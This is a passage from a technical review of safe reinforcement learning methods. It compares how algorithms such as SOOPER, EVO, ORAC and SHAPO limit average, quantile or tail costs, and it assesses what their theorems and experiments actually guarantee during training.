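The rate in the middle column stays the same because a lower limit also lowers the dose. Whenever the limit determines the dose, the noise must exceed the same margin to cause a violation, whatever τ is.

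The baseline was built to keep the expected cost below τ, so the right-hand column doesn't show that it failed. With symmetric noise, an action whose expected cost equals τ exceeds τ half the time. Dragazis and Pacchiano themselves call a direct comparison "not entirely appropriate". The figures measure how much risk of exceeding τ remains under an expected-cost limit in this setting. They don't show how much reward the stricter algorithm gave up, which would matter to anyone choosing between the two.

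A fairer comparison would use an expected-cost algorithm with a lower limit. In the dose example, lowering τ from 0.3 to 0.15 also reduces the dose to 0.30. But for a less sensitive patient with m = 0.1, the lowered limit permits the full dose, at which the patient has a 16% chance of exceeding 0.3. The realised-cost condition permits a dose of 0.51 and keeps that chance at 0.7%. Accounting for the noise at each dose therefore has a real advantage, though the simulation doesn't isolate it.

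Another experiment used NASA's data on ageing batteries, with the electric current as the dose, the change in voltage as the reward and the temperature as the cost. The researchers fitted a linear model to about half the data and treated it as the truth when they tested the algorithm on the rest. They report the algorithm's regret, which gives little evidence of how often a real battery would overheat.

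### Limits on a whole episode

In a bandit problem, an action affects only its own round, but a car that takes a corner too fast is in a worse position a second later and may have no safe manoeuvre left. Researchers usually describe problems in which actions affect later steps as constrained Markov decision processes. The process starts in a state, such as the car's position and speed. In each step, the learner takes an action, receives a reward and a cost, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy now gives the probability of each action in each state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt, or episode.

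The usual safety limit applies to the expected total cost of an episode:

E[c(s₁, a₁) + … + c(s_T, a_T)] ≤ τ,

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action in step t, and T is now the number of steps in an episode. Some papers use endless episodes and give later steps less weight. The average covers the starting state, the policy's random choices and the randomness of the environment. With τ = 10, a car may therefore crash at a cost of 900 in one drive out of 100 if the other 99 cost nothing, since the average is 9.

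Theorems about such learners often begin with the words "with high probability", although what they limit is this average. The guarantee in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ, is an example. The probability concerns the learner's knowledge of how the car responds to its controls, and doesn't limit the chance of a crash in a particular drive. The learner works as follows:

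1. Before the first episode, it draws many random models of the car that fit its prior knowledge.
2. Before each episode, it corrects every model wherever the data so far contradict it.
3. It looks for the policy with the highest expected reward whose expected cost is below a slightly lowered limit in every one of these models.
4. It drives one episode with that policy and records what happens.

If at least one of the models is close enough to the truth, a policy that is safe in all of them is also safe on average in the real car. One δ accounts for the risk that no model is close enough, and the other for the risk that the corrections are wrong.

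If a random model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being close enough, the learner needs about 3,000 models to have a 95% chance of including one that is. The researchers say that far fewer models than the theorem requires were enough in practice. For a given closeness, the learner must lower the limit by an amount that grows with the square of the episode's length. In five runs on each of two simulated balancing tasks, the researchers' learner met the limit in every episode, while one that relied only on its average model violated it in both tasks.

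### Falling back on a known safe policy

A learner that already has a safe but mediocre policy can use it as a fallback. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, propose an algorithm called SOOPER for this purpose. The safe policy might come from a simulator or from recorded data. At every step of an episode, SOOPER does the following:

1. The learner's new policy proposes an action.
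2. SOOPER adds up the costs of the episode so far.
3. It makes a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the safe policy for the rest of the episode. The estimate is higher where the learner has little data.
4. If the two together are below the limit, it takes the proposed action. Otherwise the safe policy chooses the action.

Suppose the cost limit for a drive is 10 and the car has incurred a cost of 4. The new policy proposes a short cut, and SOOPER estimates that taking it and then driving safely would add 5. The total would be 9, so the car takes the short cut, which adds 2. The new policy then proposes squeezing between two obstacles, with an estimated cost of 4.5 from there on. The total would be 10.5, so the safe policy takes over.

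Conservative bandit algorithms also return to a baseline when their budget runs low, but their baseline is equally safe in every round. A safe driving policy is less safe if it takes over when the car is already sliding towards a wall. SOOPER therefore has to check, before each risky action, that the safe policy could still keep the system safe afterwards.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. The guarantee covers only the average because the check adds the actual past cost to the *expected* future cost. Suppose the past cost is 6 and the safe policy's expected remaining cost is 3. The policy could have no further cost in 97 drives out of 100 and a crash costing 100 in the other three. The total of 9 passes the check, but three drives out of 100 end with a cost of 106.

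The learner improves its new policy in simulated episodes, which end as soon as the safe policy would take over. At that point, the learner receives a reward equal to a cautious estimate of what the safe policy would still earn. If the learner can earn more without triggering the safe policy, it learns to do so. As its estimates improve, SOOPER interrupts good policies less often, and the average regret per episode tends to zero.

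This proof requires a starting policy that is safe for every model of the car the learner initially considers possible. It also requires a known bound on the norm of the unknown function that describes how the car moves. Engineers using SafeOpt found this kind of bound hard to supply. The version Wendl and colleagues tested replaces the statistical model with a group of neural networks and treats disagreement among them as uncertainty, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it.

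They nevertheless report that SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training on all five simulated tasks they tried, with five runs per task. In these tests, the safe policy came from a simulator that differed from the environment where the learner then trained. On a real remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres, SOOPER earned roughly twice the reward of the safe policy and again stayed within the limit.

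For the simulated tasks, the researchers estimated each policy's cost from 128 drives and reported the highest estimate during training. If one drive cost 900 and the other 127 cost 1 each, the average would be about 8, which passes a limit of 10. The results support the theorem about averages, but they don't show how bad the worst drive was. Both this paper and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* leave limits on individual states to future work.

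### Limiting the worst outcomes

Other methods limit the high-cost tail of the distribution of total costs. A quantile limit requires that, say, at least 95% of episodes cost no more than τ. This is a realised-cost limit with δ = 0.05, applied to whole episodes. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean cost of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. The table compares four driving policies under a limit of 10.

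| Cost of a drive | Mean | 95% quantile | CVaR of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 in 90% of drives, 40 in 10% | 7.6 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 in 96% of drives, 100 in 4% | 8.8 | 5 | 81 |
| 4,000 in one drive out of 10,000, otherwise 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 8 |

All four policies meet a limit on the mean. The quantile limit excludes only the policy with a cost of 40 in 10% of drives, because it doesn't depend on how bad the worst 5% are. The CVaR limit also excludes the policy with a cost of 100 in 4% of drives. But it permits the policy with the worst crash, because CVaR is still an average, and a cost of 4,000 spread over the worst 500 drives out of 10,000 is only 8 per drive. When costs can't be negative, the CVaR of the worst 5% is at most 20 times the mean, so the CVaR limit also permits a disaster that is rare enough.

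A learner has to estimate the tail of the cost distribution from experience, and caution about the tail can stop it from exploring. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a maze that has two routes to the goal. The short route has a lower average cost, but a guard occasionally appears there and pushes the cost far above the limit. The long route has a fixed cost within the limit. A learner that limits the mean cost takes the short route, while one that limits CVaR should take the long one. But when the guard is rare enough, an existing algorithm called WCSAC takes neither route and never reaches the goal. The researchers think WCSAC overestimates the cost of the long route, which it has hardly tried.

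ORAC explores using a high estimate of the reward and a low estimate of the CVaR, so it tries the long route and learns that it is acceptable. Unlike LC-LUCB, which avoids actions that might be too costly, ORAC favours uncertain actions that might have a low cost. It gives extra weight to cost when even the low estimate exceeds the limit, but that doesn't prevent a costly first attempt. The CVaR limit is meant for the final policy, and ORAC can still exceed it during training.

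### Estimating a tail from a few extreme costs

Very costly episodes are rare, so there is little data about them. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a result from statistics to get more out of those few. For a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold follow approximately the same kind of curve, the generalised Pareto distribution. Under this curve, the probability that the excess is larger than z is

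(1 + ξz/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ here sets the scale and ξ, which is now a number and not noise, sets how heavy the tail is.

The EVO algorithm collects the episodes with above-average costs and fits the curve to them. It uses the curve to estimate how far a bad episode is likely to exceed the average, then requires the average plus this excess to stay within the limit. It also reuses episodes from earlier policies, after adjusting them for the change in policy, and trains more often on rare episodes with extreme costs or rewards.

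The fit can be unreliable. With σ = 5 and ξ = 0.5, one above-average episode in 100 exceeds the average by more than 90. With ξ = 0.1, only about one in 30,000 does. It is hard to estimate ξ that precisely from the 20 or so episodes that Gao and colleagues used. The theory also requires a high threshold, while EVO uses the average, which often lies in the middle of the distribution. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the fit may be poor when extreme and normal costs are close together.

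They trained EVO on eight simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25, using six runs of 10 million steps each. In the navigation tasks, where a robot has to avoid hazards or stay inside a boundary, the initial policy was unsafe, so EVO exceeded the limit at first but quickly came within it. The researchers write that it maintained "zero constraint violations" after that, but their graphs show average costs, so individual episodes may still have exceeded 25.

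Their theorem has the same restriction, since it limits the expected cost after each policy update. They also argue that violations are less likely under EVO than under methods that limit the mean, but the proof compares two upper bounds, and a lower upper bound doesn't guarantee a lower probability. Gao and colleagues counted the share of episodes above the limit during training, but they report it only as part of a score that divides the average reward by that share. EVO scored best on seven of the eight tasks and slightly below an algorithm called Saute on the other. On the task where a simple robot must reach a goal, EVO scored 0.275, compared with 0.175 for CPO, a standard method that limits the mean. The gap could come from higher rewards, fewer violations or both.

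### Making updates more cautious

*SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes keeping total cost low during training from avoiding policies that have a low average cost but occasionally a very high one. Its method changes how an existing algorithm updates its policy. At each update, it finds the small change that would most worsen the current policy's performance, calculates an improvement from that worsened policy, and applies the improvement to the original policy.

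This makes the learner react more strongly to rare harmful actions. Mani and colleagues analyse a simple case where the policy draws its actions from a bell curve. With their example setting, a harmful action three standard deviations from the centre changes the policy about 30% more than it would in an ordinary update, while an equally rare beneficial action changes it about 24% less. For actions one standard deviation away, the difference is about 1%.

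The researchers added SHAPO to several existing algorithms and trained them on four simulated tasks, with five runs each. Safety, reward or both improved on every task. In two of the tasks, a robot had to run without falling, and each fall counted as a violation. SHAPO lowered the 95th percentile of the cost per episode for a four-legged robot. For a two-legged one, the 95th percentile stayed near 1, so at least about one episode in 20 still ended in a fall, and the researchers reported an improvement at the 80th percentile instead. Because the training was simulated, the learner could start from a random policy and fall as often as it needed to.

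### Guarantees during training

The methods differ in what their proofs cover while the learner is still training.

| Method | What it limits | Guarantee during training |
|---|---|---|
| Dragazis and Pacchiano | The realised cost of each round | At most a probability δ of a violation in each round, if the confidence sets are right |
| *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* | The policy's expected total cost | Holds in all episodes with probability at least 1 − 2δ |
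| SOOPER | The policy's expected total cost | Holds in all episodes with probability at least 1 − δ |
| EVO | An estimated quantile of the total cost | An upper bound on the expected cost after each update |
| ORAC | The mean of the worst total costs | None |
| SHAPO | Nothing directly, as it modifies other algorithms | None |

Only the bandit method guarantees anything about individual outcomes, and its guarantee assumes that the learner can always choose a dose of zero and that earlier doses don't affect a patient's reaction. The robot method of Mestres and colleagues, which uses the expected number of unsafe steps, does limit the chance of any failure in an episode, but it has to estimate that number from trial runs.

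Experiments could fill part of the gap if they reported individual episodes. If none of N independent episodes exceeds the limit, the true violation rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. Each of EVO's runs contained at least 10,000 episodes, so a run without violations could have supported a violation rate below about 0.03%, averaged over the policies it used. Showing that fewer than one episode in a million ends in disaster would take about 3 million episodes without a disaster.
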